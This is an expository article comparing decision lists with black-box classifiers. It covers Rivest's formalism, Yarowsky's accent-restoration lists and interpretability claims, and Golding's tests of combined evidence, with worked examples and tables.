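# Decision lists and black-box classifiers: how far a decision list's advantage in reading, auditing and editing extends

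## What is a decision list, and what is a black box?

A decision list, also called a rule list, is a classifier made of if-then rules in a fixed order. To classify a case, a person or a computer starts at the top, stops at the first rule that matches, and gives that rule's answer. Rivest (1987) introduced the form in *Learning Decision Lists* as a way to represent logical functions that a computer can learn from examples. In 1994 the computational linguist David Yarowsky argued that people can understand and edit such lists, sorted by strength of evidence, more easily than the "impenetrable black boxes" of other machine learning. How far that holds depends on what makes something a black box and on what a person wants to do with the classifier.

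### Classifiers, features and rules

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts e-mails into "spam" and "not spam". Other examples in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* are programs that identify the language of a sentence or the species of a tree. A classifier assigns a class using facts about the case, called features.

The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* has a table of ten invented houses. Each house has three features: location (good or bad), size (small, medium or big) and policy on pets. The class to predict is the house's value, which is low, ok or high. These ten houses are the training data, the examples with known classes from which an algorithm builds the classifier. Test data are other houses of known value that the algorithm has not used. They matter because an algorithm can fit its training data too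 well. If street address were a feature, the algorithm could build a classifier that matches all ten houses perfectly but is useless for predicting the value of any other house.

A condition is a test on one feature, such as "location = good". A rule joins one or more conditions to a class. One common way to build a list, sequential covering, is to find a good rule, remove the houses it covers, and look for the next rule among the rest. On the ten houses this can produce the following list:

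1. If size = big and location = good, then value = high.
2. Else if location = good, then value = ok.
3. Else value = low.

Rule 1 covers two houses, both of high value. Of the eight that remain, three have a good location, and two of those have the value "ok". The last five all have a bad location, and three of them have a low value, so line 3 predicts "low". Line 3 is the default rule, which has no conditions and applies to every case that no earlier rule matched. The whole list gets seven of the ten houses right.

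The cases left over at a given point in the list are called the residual data, and rule 2 describes only the residual data after rule 1. In the full table, three of the houses with a good location have a high value and two have an "ok" value, so anyone who reads rule 2 alone will form a false belief about good locations.

### Rivest's definition

Rivest worked with features that are either true (1) or false (0), and with two classes, also 1 and 0. A decision list L is a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ). Each f is a set of conditions that must all hold, each v is 0 or 1, and the last f is always true. For a case x, L(x) equals vⱼ, where j is the smallest index for which fⱼ(x) is true. Every case gets exactly one answer, because the last pair matches everything and only the first match counts.

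Rivest's example has five features, x₁ to x₅, and four lines:

| Line | Conditions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ true, x₃ false | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ false, x₂ true, x₅ true | 1 |
| 3 | x₃ false, x₄ false | 1 |
| 4 | always true | 0 |

In the case (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), only x₅ is true. Line 1 requires x₁ to be true and line 2 requires x₂ to be true, so both fail. Line 3 requires x₃ and x₄ to be false, and they are. Line 3 therefore fires, meaning that its conditions hold and those of every earlier line do not, and the answer is 1.

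For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), in which only x₁ is true, line 1 applies and the answer is 0. The conditions of line 3 also hold, and line 3 would have given 1. Swapping lines 1 and 3 would therefore change the answer to 1 without changing either rule.

Rivest suggested thinking of a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, which appear near the top. Line 3 gives a general pattern, that the answer is 1 when x₃ and x₄ are both false. Line 1 makes an exception of the cases where x₁ is true. Shop hours have the same structure. If today is a public holiday, the shop is closed; else if it is a weekday, the shop is open; else it is closed.

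Rivest mainly studied how to learn decision lists from examples. If each rule can have at most k conditions, for a fixed k, a simple procedure finds a list that fits all the examples whenever one exists. It finds any set of conditions whose matching examples all belong to one class, adds that set as the next rule, removes those examples, and repeats. An early choice never blocks a later one, because a list that fits the whole sample also fits any part of it. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. But the resulting list may be long, and short lists are easier for people to read. Rivest noted that finding the shortest list that fits the examples is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

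### The same classifier as a tree, a set and a weighted sum

The house list has equivalents in three other common forms. All four versions below give the same answer for every possible house.

| Form | The house classifier in that form |
|---|---|
| Decision list | If big and good location: high. Else if good location: ok. Else: low. |
| Decision tree | Is the location good? If no: low. If yes, is the house big? If yes: high. If no: ok. |
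| Decision set | If big and good location: high. If not big and good location: ok. If bad location: low. |
| Weighted sum | 2 points for a good location, 1 point for a big house. 3 points: high. 2 points: ok. Fewer: low. |

A decision list classifies a case as soon as a rule matches, whereas in a decision tree either answer to a question may lead to another question. Rivest observed that lists have a simpler structure than trees but allow more complicated tests at each step. He also proved that lists with at most k conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more. But a list of 1,024 rules may need 1,023 checks before it reaches the default, while a balanced tree with 1,024 end points classifies any case in ten questions.

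A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed it as easier to read than a list because each rule stands on its own. The second rule of the house set states "not big", which the list leaves the reader to infer. In their medical example, the third rule of a decision list predicts diabetes from body mass index and an age of 60 or more. The reader must infer from the first two rules that it applies only to patients who are not smokers aged 50 or more with a respiratory illness and are not at risk of depression. Each later rule likewise applies only to patients whom no earlier rule covers.

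In a rule set, two rules may match the same case and disagree, or no rule may match. Lakkaraju and colleagues handle this with a tie-breaking procedure and a default class, and one or the other decided between 14% and 22% of cases in their experiments. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) argues that most methods that claim to learn unordered sets impose an implicit order on the rules, so the rules can't be read independently. A set is easier to read than a list only to the extent that its rules rarely overlap.

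A weighted sum multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. Short weighted sums, called scoring systems, are common in medicine and criminal justice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one for the risk of re-arrest. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests and another for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and it subtracts a point for release at 40 or later. The total, which includes two further items, corresponds to a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%. Every feature counts in every case, and a point subtracted for one feature can cancel a point added for another. In a decision list, the rules below the one that fires have no influence, however much evidence they contain.

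### Too complex, or secret

A neural network is made largely of weighted sums. The result of each sum passes through a simple curve and becomes an input to further sums in the next layer. A reader can take in one weighted sum with five terms, but nobody can take in millions of them nested many layers deep. People call a classifier a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as in this case, or because it is proprietary, and Rudin separates these two meanings.

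Deep neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots and image recognition, are the standard example of a classifier that is too complicated to follow. Even when a developer has published all the weights, someone with enough computing power to reproduce each answer may still be unable to follow how the network reached it.

COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is the standard example of a secret model. According to Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, it dates from 1998 and has assessed more than a million offenders, and its maker, Equivant, refuses to release the software's details. Experts designed it from surveys, and a score requires more than 130 factors. Yet Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret the model if the company published it.

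The two kinds of black box need different remedies. Publishing COMPAS would let people see how it works, but publishing a deep network would not make it understandable. An outside investigator can see which features a complicated but public model uses and can examine its parts, but may not even be able to run a simple but secret model on cases of their choosing. Rudin adds that secrecy encourages complexity, because rivals could easily reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs, which gives the owner a reason to complicate it.

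Some researchers explain a black box by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it, and a decision list can serve as the surrogate. But Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and even when the two agree, the surrogate may use different features. A decision list that imitates a classifier is therefore less reliable as an explanation than one that makes the predictions itself.

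A decision list can be a black box in both senses, secret or too complicated to understand. A company can keep even a three-rule list secret. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Any advantage over black boxes therefore depends on the list's length and whether it is disclosed as much as on its if-then form.

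### Reading, auditing and editing

Lipton argues that "interpretable" has no formal technical meaning, although papers routinely claim the property for their models, so asking whether decision lists are more interpretable is too vague. Some researchers want interpretability for trust, others to find causes or check for fairness. Some use the word to mean transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works and can cover the whole model, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it. Others mean explanations after the fact, like those people give for their own decisions even though no one can trace what happened in the brain.

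Even for rule-based models, researchers judge interpretability in different ways. Lakkaraju and colleagues score a decision set by how many rules it has, how long they are and how much they overlap. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, call interpretability subjective and look instead at how concisely a model justifies a given prediction. Rudin argues that interpretability varies with the domain and can have no all-purpose definition. A decision list may do well by one standard and badly by another, so it is more useful to ask what a person can do with it.

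Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work of computing one prediction, and both matter to someone reading a decision list. Following one decision requires checking a few rules if an early one fires and nearly the whole list if the default does. A reader can hold the entire model in mind only when the list is short. Even for one decision, the rule that fires explains the result only together with the failure of every rule above it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding a minimal set of facts that guarantees a list's answer is computationally hard.

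They may want to audit it for faults and unfairness, which takes knowledge from outside the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk. Accuracy on test data would not have exposed the fault, since the asthma patients in that data had received the same aggressive treatment. In the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It could label everything orange a basketball and still score well on test images from the same collection.

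Or they may want to edit it, which means changing its behaviour on purpose. If the pneumonia model were a decision list with a rule for asthma, a doctor could delete that rule. The next rule that matched them would then apply to the patients it used to cover, so the doctor would also need to know the rules further down the list.

Someone who can read, audit or edit a classifier cannot necessarily do the other two. If the owner allows it, an auditor can check a neural network for unfairness without reading it, by running it on matched cases from two groups and comparing the answers. An engineer can also change the network without reading it, by training it on new examples. A doctor can read every line of a short decision list, follow each decision correctly, and still see nothing wrong with the line on asthma. An experiment that times people as they read decision lists measures reading, so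 it doesn't show whether they would catch the asthma rule or could remove it safely.

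## How does a list sorted by strength of evidence work, and what did its author claim for it?

French and Spanish text often lacks its accents, and a program that restores them has to choose between words that differ only in their accents. The letters "cote", for example, can stand for côte (coast) or côté (side). Yarowsky's *Decision Lists for Lexical Ambiguity Resolution* (1994) showed how to build a decision list for each ambiguous spelling. The classes are the accented forms and the features are the words nearby, so a typical rule is "if the previous word is *la*, choose côte".

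Accent restoration was a convenient test because anyone can strip the accents from correctly written text and use the original as the answer key. A test on word meanings needs people to label every example by hand.

### Counting the neighbours

The program first counts the accented forms of every word in a large body of text. Yarowsky used 49 million words of Spanish from the Associated Press news agency, 19 million words of French from the debates of the Canadian Parliament, and another million from the newspaper *Le Monde*. Most words had only one form and need no list. "Cout", for instance, was coût all 330 times. "Cote" had four forms: côté 2,645 times, côte 1,040 times, cote 99 times and coté 15 times. His worked example covers the two most common forms, so a list built from it can never produce the other two, which make up about 3% of occurrences.

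For each occurrence of "cote", the program then stores the words on either side, labels the example with the original form, and removes the accents. One training example is "vivre sur notre cote ouest toujours verte" (to live on our ever-green west coast), with the label côte. Another is "passe de notre cote de la frontiere" (passes on our side of the border), with the label côté.

Next, the program counts how often each neighbouring word occurs with each form. Linguists call a word's habitual neighbours its collocations. Yarowsky counted the word just before the target, the word just after, pairs of words around it, and any word within a window of *k* words on either side. A window of three or four words suits grammatical choices, and 20 to 50 words suits choices that depend on the topic. For French he used only the words themselves. For Spanish he added root forms, parts of speech from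 a dictionary, and classes such as "weekday".

### From counts to a sorted list

A collocation is strong evidence if it occurs almost entirely with one form. Yarowsky measured this as

evidence strength = | log ( Pr(côte | collocation) / Pr(côté | collocation) ) |

where Pr(côte | collocation) is the probability that the word is côte when that collocation is present. Both probabilities are counts divided by the same total, so their ratio is just the ratio of the two counts. The absolute value puts evidence for côte and evidence for côté on one scale.

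The ratio breaks down when a count is zero. "Du cote" occurred 536 times with côté and never with côte, which would make its strength infinite. A count of 1 to 0 would also give infinite strength, although one example is very little evidence. Smoothing solves this by adjusting the raw counts, in the simplest version by adding a small constant to both. With a constant of 0.1 and natural logarithms, "du cote" has a strength of ln(536.1 / 0.1) = 8.59. "La cote" occurred 766 times with côte and once with côté, which gives ln(766.1 / 1.1) = 6.55. The word "opposition" nearby, with 39 occurrences for côté and none for côte, gives 5.97, and "poisson" (fish) nearby, with 20 for côte and none for côté, gives 5.30.

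The program sorts the collocations by strength, and the sorted table is the decision list. Yarowsky published counts for twelve collocations of "cote", which produce this list:

| Line | If the text contains | Count with côte | Count with côté | Strength | Then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | du cote (of the) | 0 | 536 | 8.59 | côté |
| 2 | un cote (a) | 0 | 216 | 7.68 | côté |
| 3 | la cote (the) | 766 | 1 | 6.55 | côte |
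| 4 | cote du gouvernement (of the government) | 0 | 62 | 6.43 | côté |
| 5 | "opposition" nearby | 0 | 39 | 5.97 | côté |
| 6 | cote ouest (west) | 288 | 1 | 5.57 | côte |
| 7 | cote a cote (side by side) | 23 | 0 | 5.44 | côte |
| 8 | "ports" nearby | 22 | 0 | 5.40 | côte |
| 9 | "poisson" nearby (fish) | 20 | 0 | 5.30 | côte |
| 10 | cote est (east) | 174 | 3 | 4.03 | côte |
| 11 | notre cote (our) | 10 | 70 | 1.94 | côté |
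| 12 | cote du (of the) | 55 | 156 | 1.04 | côté |
| Default | none of the above | | | | côté |

He did not state the base of his logarithms, but his score of 8.28 for one Spanish collocation, with counts of 31 to 0, fits base 2 with a constant of 0.1. Changing the base multiplies every strength by the same number, so it doesn't affect the order of the list.

Raising the smoothing constant from 0.1 to 0.2 moves "cote ouest" above "opposition", which changes the classification of a sentence containing both from côté to côte. Yarowsky chose the constant by trial, keeping the value that classified best, and found that values between 0.1 and 0.25 tended to work. The finished list does not show which constant was used.

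Adding the same constant to every count is also crude. In *Homograph Disambiguation in Text-to-speech Synthesis*, a later chapter on words with two pronunciations, Yarowsky preferred to set aside part of the training data and measure how well collocations with a given count predicted the pronunciation there. For a collocation seen only once, the result depends on its type. If it is a content word, such as a noun, right next to the ambiguous word, the odds are about 92 to 8 that the pronunciation will be the same next time. If it is a word like "of" between 5 and 50 words away, the odds are about even, so the observation doesn't help predict the pronunciation.

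### Classifying a phrase

To restore the accents in "vivre sur notre cote ouest toujours verte", the program reads down the list until a line matches. Lines 1 to 3 fail because "cote" does not follow "du", "un" or "la". Lines 4 and 5 fail because "du gouvernement" does not come after it and "opposition" is not nearby. Line 6 matches because the next word is "ouest", so the program correctly chooses côte and stops. Line 11 would also have matched, because the word before is "notre", and would have given côté.

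None of the twelve lines matches "appeler l'autre cote de l'atlantique" (to call the other side of the Atlantic), so the default rule gives the most common form, côté, which is again correct.

A person who knows some French can see why most of the lines are there. Côté is masculine and côte is feminine, so the articles "un" and "la" show which word is meant. Ports and fish are associated with coasts. The lines on the government and the opposition probably come from the parliamentary debates, in which members refer to the two sides of the chamber. Line 7 correctly chooses the word for coast in "cote a cote". The phrase means "side by side", but French spells it *côte à côte*. Someone who changed that line based on the English meanings alone would introduce an error.

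### Pruning

A list of every word that has occurred near "cote" would be very long, so Yarowsky removed lines in several ways. One was to delete lines that can never apply because a more general line above them always matches first. In his list for the Spanish "terminara", which may be a past subjunctive or, with an accent, "will finish", the top line covers any preposition followed by "que terminara". Since *de* and *para* are prepositions, the lower lines for "de que terminara" and "para que terminara" can be deleted without changing any answers. The French list can keep both "cote du gouvernement" and "cote du" because the more specific line comes first.

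Yarowsky also ran each finished list on its training data and on some examples he had held back, and deleted every line that gave more wrong answers than right ones.

A last, optional step deletes the lines that were never used in that trial run. It cut the size of the lists by more than 90%, but performance fell by 3%, because some of the deleted lines would have been useful on new text. If that means 3 percentage points, a list that was right 98% of the time would drop to 95%, more than doubling its errors.

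Yarowsky did not use this step for the results he reported, so his accuracy figures are for the long lists. The lists he printed to show how readable the method is are, in his words, "highly abbreviated". He did not report how many lines a full list had. The step would shrink a list of 2,000 lines to fewer than 200, which a person could at least read through.

### How well the lists restored accents

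Yarowsky trained each list on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until he had tested on all five. On Spanish text as a whole, the program's choices matched the original for 99.6% of words. A program that always chose the most common form would have scored 98.7%.

The baseline is high because 82% of the words in the text had only one possible form. On the other 18%, the lists agreed with the original 98% of the time, compared with 93% for always choosing the most common form. Across the whole text, the lists reduced errors from about one word in 75 to one in 250.

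He also reported results for 23 of the hardest pairs, in which the less common form occurs often enough to cause many errors. Agreement ranged from 78% to 98%, and 18 of the 23 pairs were above 90%. These are seven of them:

| Pair | Decision list | Always the commonest form | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| anuncio / anunció (announcement / announced) | 98.4% | 57% | 9,459 |
| côté / côte (side / coast) | 98.1% | 69% | 3,893 |
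| paso / pasó (step / happened) | 96.4% | 50% | 6,383 |
| traité / traite (treaty / draft) | 95.6% | 71% | 2,865 |
| secretaria / secretaría (secretary / secretariat) | 84.5% | 52% | 1,065 |
| terminara / terminará (subjunctive / future of "finish") | 82.9% | 59% | 218 |
| llegara / llegará (subjunctive / future of "arrive") | 78.4% | 64% | 860 |

The method does best where the two forms have different neighbouring words. The subjunctive and future forms of a Spanish verb share many of theirs. "Que" came before one form of "terminara" 42 times and before the other 37 times, so it is hardly evidence for either. Some verbs also have few examples, so Yarowsky trained a general list on pooled verbs with the same endings, and used it wherever it did well enough compared with the verb's own list.

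These figures measure agreement with the published text, which contains mistakes. In one sample, 3.7% of the accents that belonged on í were missing. A judge fluent in Spanish examined the disagreements over "anuncio" and found the news agency's text wrong in 56% of them. The lists' true accuracy was therefore somewhat higher than the figures in the table.

Yarowsky (1994) found in *A Comparison of Corpus-based Techniques for Restoring Accents in Spanish and French* that the decision lists also did better than two established methods on the same problem. One was a tagger, which predicts a word's grammatical category from the categories of its neighbours. The other was a Bayesian classifier, which combines the evidence from all the words nearby.

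### Four criteria and a verdict

Yarowsky favored decision lists mainly for reasons other than accuracy. Other researchers had observed that very different methods perform about equally well when given the same evidence. If so, he argued, the choice between methods should depend on four other criteria: how easily the method can take in new kinds of evidence, how easy its output is to understand, whether people can edit the result by hand, and how simple it is to implement and apply to new problems. He judged that decision lists do very well on all four, especially compared with the "impenetrable black boxes" of other machine learning. This argument assumes roughly equal accuracy, so where a black box is clearly more accurate, a user has to weigh that against the four criteria.

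A decision list can take in any new feature if the program can count how often it occurs with each class. The feature gets its own line and strength, and the existing lines keep theirs. This is safe because only one line decides each case. A single Spanish word may match several lines, as itself, as a root form, as a noun and as a member of a class such as "weekday". Adding up these matches would count much the same fact four times, unless someone did the difficult work of modelling how the features overlap. A decision list uses only the strongest match, and in Yarowsky's test on 20 other ambiguous words, ignoring the rest rarely changed the answer.

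Yarowsky compared the list to a recipe, with the most useful evidence first. The conditions are ordinary words, the order shows which of them matter most, and each answer comes from one line. In the chapter on pronunciation, he widened the criterion of understanding to include the reasons for any given classification. For "notre cote ouest" the reason would be that "ouest" comes next. His lists also have an advantage over the list of house prices, in which rule 2 was true only of the residual data. He calculated each strength from all the training examples, so the 766 to 1 for "la cote" is true of the whole text, whatever stands above it in the list. All of this helps more with understanding a single line or decision than with grasping a list of several thousand lines as a whole.

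Yarowsky wrote that people can easily change patterns or add new ones, because each line is a separate statement. Suppose the twelve-line list is applied to "en Cote d'Ivoire" (in Ivory Coast). No line matches, and the default wrongly gives côté. An editor can fix this without retraining by adding the line "if *d'Ivoire* follows, choose côte", but can't add such a line to a neural network. The editor must still decide where the new line goes, because it has no counts to rank it by. At the bottom of the list, it would fail on a sentence about the opposition in Ivory Coast, since line 5 would match first.

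Decision lists are simple to build, requiring little more than counting and sorting. Yarowsky first developed the method to help speech synthesizers pronounce ambiguous words, then adapted it to restore accents with almost no change to the code. Extending it to French took days and no dictionary, whereas a good grammatical tagger typically took several person-years. The developers of Festival, a speech synthesizer, later adopted his lists because they considered them easier to build than full decision trees and good enough for the typical ambiguous word.

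### What Yarowsky did not test

Yarowsky did not test whether people could understand or edit his decision lists. The only person whose judgement he reported in the 1994 experiments was the Spanish speaker who checked the disputed accents. Nobody had to predict or explain a list's answer, or find and repair a faulty line. He offered printed extracts to show that the lists were readable, but he gave no example of editing one. He also named no particular black box. On accents, he compared decision lists with a tagger and a Bayesian classifier, and he mentioned neural networks only as one of several methods that combine evidence. The chapter on pronunciation repeats the claim almost word for word and adds 13-line lists for "bass" and "lead", but it does not test them on readers either.

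The nearest thing to a test is Yarowsky's 1995 paper, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. A person looked at 30 to 60 words that often occur near an ambiguous word and decided which meaning each one indicates. For "crane", the words might include "flock" and "bulldozer". This typically took less than two minutes. Decision lists that started from these judgements labelled 95.5% of examples correctly, against 96.1% for lists trained on examples that people had labelled one by one. So people can quickly and reliably judge single pieces of evidence of the kind these lists contain. But the person judged the words separately, before any list existed, and so never had to follow the order of a list or work out what a change to it would do.

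Later researchers took the claim for granted. In *Man vs. Machine*, Brill and Ngai included the accent program among rule-based systems and wrote that many such systems learn 50 to 300 simple rules that people easily understand. They then had 11 students write and revise ordered rules for marking simple noun phrases, but they measured the rules' accuracy, not how well anyone understood them. The best three students came close to the accuracy of a machine trained on the same text. In a follow-up, *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky found that people got better results by labelling examples for a machine to learn from than by spending the same time writing rules. In both experiments, each rule acted on the output of the ones before it, so the students were not working with decision lists.

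## What is lost when only the strongest piece of evidence counts?

When the accent program chose côte in "vivre sur notre cote ouest", it stopped at "ouest" and did not use "notre", a weaker clue for côté. The decision is easy to read because the answer comes from one line. But the program would also have stopped at "ouest" if ten weaker clues had pointed to côté. Whether that matters depends on how often the unused clues would change the answer, and how often they would improve it.

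### The list as a lopsided vote

A decision list with two classes gives the same answers as a vote in which each line has more votes than all the lines below it put together. Rivest's four-line list becomes such a vote if the default gets 1 vote and the number doubles with each step up:

| Line | Conditions | Votes for | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ true, x₃ false | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | x₁ false, x₂ true, x₅ true | 1 | 4 |
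| 3 | x₃ false, x₄ false | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | always true | 0 | 1 |

Every line whose conditions hold now counts, not just the first. When only x₁ is true, lines 1 and 4 give 9 votes to the answer 0 and line 3 gives 2 votes to the answer 1, so the answer is 0, as before. When only x₅ is true, line 3 beats the default by 2 votes to 1, so the answer is 1. The lower lines can never overturn a higher one, because each line has more votes than all the lines below it combined. For example, 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1.

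When a decision list is written as a weighted vote, the weights become extreme as the list grows. If each rule gets twice the votes of the next, the first rule in a list of 20 rules and a default gets 1,048,576 votes. Some lists need less steep weights, because a rule only has to outweigh the later rules that disagree with it. But Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, cite a 1994 result by Beigel which implies that for some lists the weights must grow exponentially with the length. The scoring systems that doctors and courts use usually have weights of similar size, so three minor factors can outweigh a major one, which can't happen in a decision list.

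Every two-class decision list can be written as a weighted vote, but many weighted votes make very long lists. Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness when a patient has at least 5 of 10 signs. A scoring system can state this in one line, with a point for each sign and a diagnosis at 5 points. In a decision list, the first rule needs at least five conditions, such as "if signs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are present, diagnose the illness". A list with one rule for each combination of five signs has 252 rules. Listing the combinations of six missing signs that exclude the illness still takes 210. With 20 signs and a threshold of 10, listing the combinations that lead to a diagnosis takes 184,756 rules.

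Each of the 252 rules is easy to read, but a person could read all of them without noticing that together they only check whether at least five signs are present. Decision lists therefore work poorly for problems where many signs have similar weight, and well for those where a single sign is often close to decisive. Yarowsky defends relying on a single clue by arguing that ambiguous words are mostly a problem of the second kind.

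### Yarowsky's defence

Yarowsky compared two versions of the same program on 20 ambiguous words with two meanings each. Both took their clues from the words within four places of the ambiguous one, but one version used only the strongest clue and the other combined all the clues that matched.

| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | 92% |
| Both versions wrong | 6% |
| Only the single best clue right | 1.3% |
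| Only the combined evidence right | 0.7% |

Using only the strongest clue gave the right answer 93.3% of the time, and combining all the evidence did so 92.7% of the time. Yarowsky called the difference significant, at 1.9 standard deviations from an even split. When the two methods disagreed, the single clue was right in 65% of cases. That is 1.9 standard deviations from even if there were about 40 disagreements, so its lead probably rests on about 26 cases to 14. The table is good evidence that the extra clues rarely matter for words like these, but weak evidence that leaving them out helps. Yarowsky also noted that other classification tasks may behave differently.

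The first of his two reasons for the result is that a word tends to keep the same sense in a given collocation. Yarowsky had shown this in *One Sense Per Collocation* (1993), using a collection of 380 million words and several kinds of two-way ambiguity, including words that sound alike. For example, "foreign" came before "aid" 718 times and before "aide" once, in a misspelling in a news report. Across the types of collocation he studied, the same neighbour went with the same meaning 90% to 99% of the time. When most clues are this reliable, the clues in a sentence will usually agree, and adding them up gives the same answer as using the strongest one alone.

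The second reason is that clues overlap, so adding them up counts some facts more than once.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If a member of the Canadian Parliament mentions "la cote du Labrador" (the coast of Labrador) and then refers to the opposition, three lines of the decision list for "cote" match. "La cote" points to côte with a strength of 6.55, "opposition" points to côté with 5.97, and "cote du" points to côté with 1.04. The list uses only "la cote" and correctly chooses côte. Adding the strengths would wrongly choose côté, by 7.01 to 6.55.

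The sum goes wrong because it includes the prior odds three times, once in each strength. Côté is the more common word, by 2,645 to 1,040, so the odds are about 2.5 to 1 in its favour (a logarithm of 0.93) before the program looks at any neighbour. Yarowsky's strengths come straight from the counts, so each already includes these prior odds. The clearest example is "cote du", whose counts of 156 to 55 favour côté by 2.8 to 1. This is hardly different from the prior odds, so the counts are little evidence for côté.

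A Bayesian classifier avoids this by starting with the prior odds and then adding only what each clue changes:

| Evidence | Points to | Yarowsky's strength | Prior odds counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | côté | (inside each strength) | 0.93 |
| la cote | côte | 6.55 | 7.48 |
| "opposition" nearby | côté | 5.97 | 5.04 |
| cote du | côté | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Total for côte | | 6.55 | 7.48 |
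| Total for côté | | 7.01 | 6.08 |

The Bayesian sum gives côte, as the list does, so this example is an objection to careless adding but not to a careful method of combining evidence.

The other kind of double counting is harder to remove. For example, a sentence might begin "d'un cote, les ports" (on the one hand, the ports) and later mention "poisson" (fish). The decision list stops at the masculine "un" and correctly chooses côté. In a Bayesian sum, even with the prior odds counted once, "ports" and "poisson" have a combined weight of 12.57 against 7.68 for "un", so the program wrongly chooses côte (coast) at odds of more than 100 to 1.

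With only one of the two nautical words, the sum would have given the correct answer. The error arises because the simple Bayesian method treats clues as independent. Texts that mention ports often mention fish too, so the second word adds much less evidence than the method counts. Yarowsky gave a similar example, in which a masculine article should determine the answer however many words about the sea surround it.

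### A test on confusable words

Golding (1995), in *A Bayesian hybrid method for context-sensitive spelling correction*, set out to show that using all the evidence could do better than using only the strongest piece. He studied errors that ordinary spell checkers miss because the wrong word is also a real word, such as "desert" for "dessert". He collected 18 sets of words that people confuse, such as "peace" and "piece", then trained his programs on a million words of American English and tested them on 750,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

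Both of his main methods used the same clues, which were nearby words and short patterns of words and parts of speech. The decision list used only the strongest match. The Bayesian method started with how common each word was, then went through the whole sorted list and used every clue that matched. To limit double counting, it skipped any pattern that overlapped with a stronger one it had already used.

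The combined method beat the list on 13 of the 18 sets of words that people confuse, tied on 4 and lost on 1. The largest gap was on "between" and "among", where the combined method scored 78.6% and the list 65.9%. Most of the other gaps were small, with a median of 0.6 percentage points. Four of the 13 wins, on the sets containing "effect", "council", "rise" and "sight", were by a single test sentence each. Golding's description, a "modest but consistent improvement", seems right.

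That improvement makes the classifier harder to read, but less so than replacing the list with a neural network would. Golding's combined method still uses a sorted table of ordinary words and patterns. To explain a decision, someone would have to find all the matching lines and add up perhaps five or ten numbers instead of reading one, but all of them are visible in the table.

### How the ranking decides the answer

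Golding traced the failure on "between" and "among" to the way the list ranked its clues. Nearby words alone scored 75.9% and patterns alone scored 73.0%, but the list that combined the two scored only 65.9%. Since only one clue decides, ranking a weak clue too high can make the list much less accurate.

Yarowsky's measure scores a clue by how reliably it goes with one word. Golding's example is "arid", which might occur 10 times near "desert" and once near "dessert". The measure rates this as strong evidence for "desert", even if "desert" is ten times as common as "dessert" in the whole text. In that case chance alone would produce the 10 to 1 ratio, so "arid" isn't evidence for either word. Golding therefore tried a second measure, the uncertainty coefficient, which takes into account how common each word is. It gives "arid" a score of 0 in that case, and 0.402 if "dessert" is the one that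 is ten times as common.

The second measure sounds like an improvement, but it did no better overall. Yarowsky's measure won on 9 sets and the new one on 8, with one tie, and the differences were often large:

| Words | Always the commonest word | List, Yarowsky's measure | List, second measure | All clues combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between / among | 53.8% | 65.9% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| I / me | 88.6% | 98.0% | 80.8% | 98.5% |
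| being / begin | 78.0% | 84.2% | 93.3% | 86.9% |
| past / passed | 86.1% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| your / you're | 72.6% | 86.8% | 89.6% | 90.1% |

On "I" and "me", the list with the second measure did worse than a program that always chose "I", but on "between" and "among" the same measure made the list better than the combined method. Picking the better measure for each set in hindsight would have produced lists that beat the combined method on 8 of the 18 sets. Golding could not tell in advance which measure would suit which words, and left the question open.

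This weakens the idea that a list's order shows which evidence matters most. The order shows which evidence ranks highest on one measure, and a different, equally reasonable measure can give a list that is also easy to read but 14 points better or 17 points worse. The combined method depends less on the ranking, because a clue in the wrong place still has only its own weight.

Neither method was the best available for every set. Golding also ran a program by Yves Schabes that used the sequence of parts of speech to compare the probability of the whole sentence with each word in place. It scored 97.8% on "being" and "begin", which belong to different grammatical patterns. On "between" and "among", which are both prepositions, it did no better than always choosing the more common word.

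### From Senseval to language models

Choosing between two words spelled alike is a simple form of word-sense disambiguation, which means deciding which meaning a word has in a given context. Senseval, a series of public competitions in this task, began in 1997, according to Edmonds in *SENSEVAL-2*. Decision lists were among the most successful systems in the first competition, and *Exploring automatic word sense disambiguation with decision lists and the Web* concluded that they were a simple and very fast way to get state-of-the-art results.

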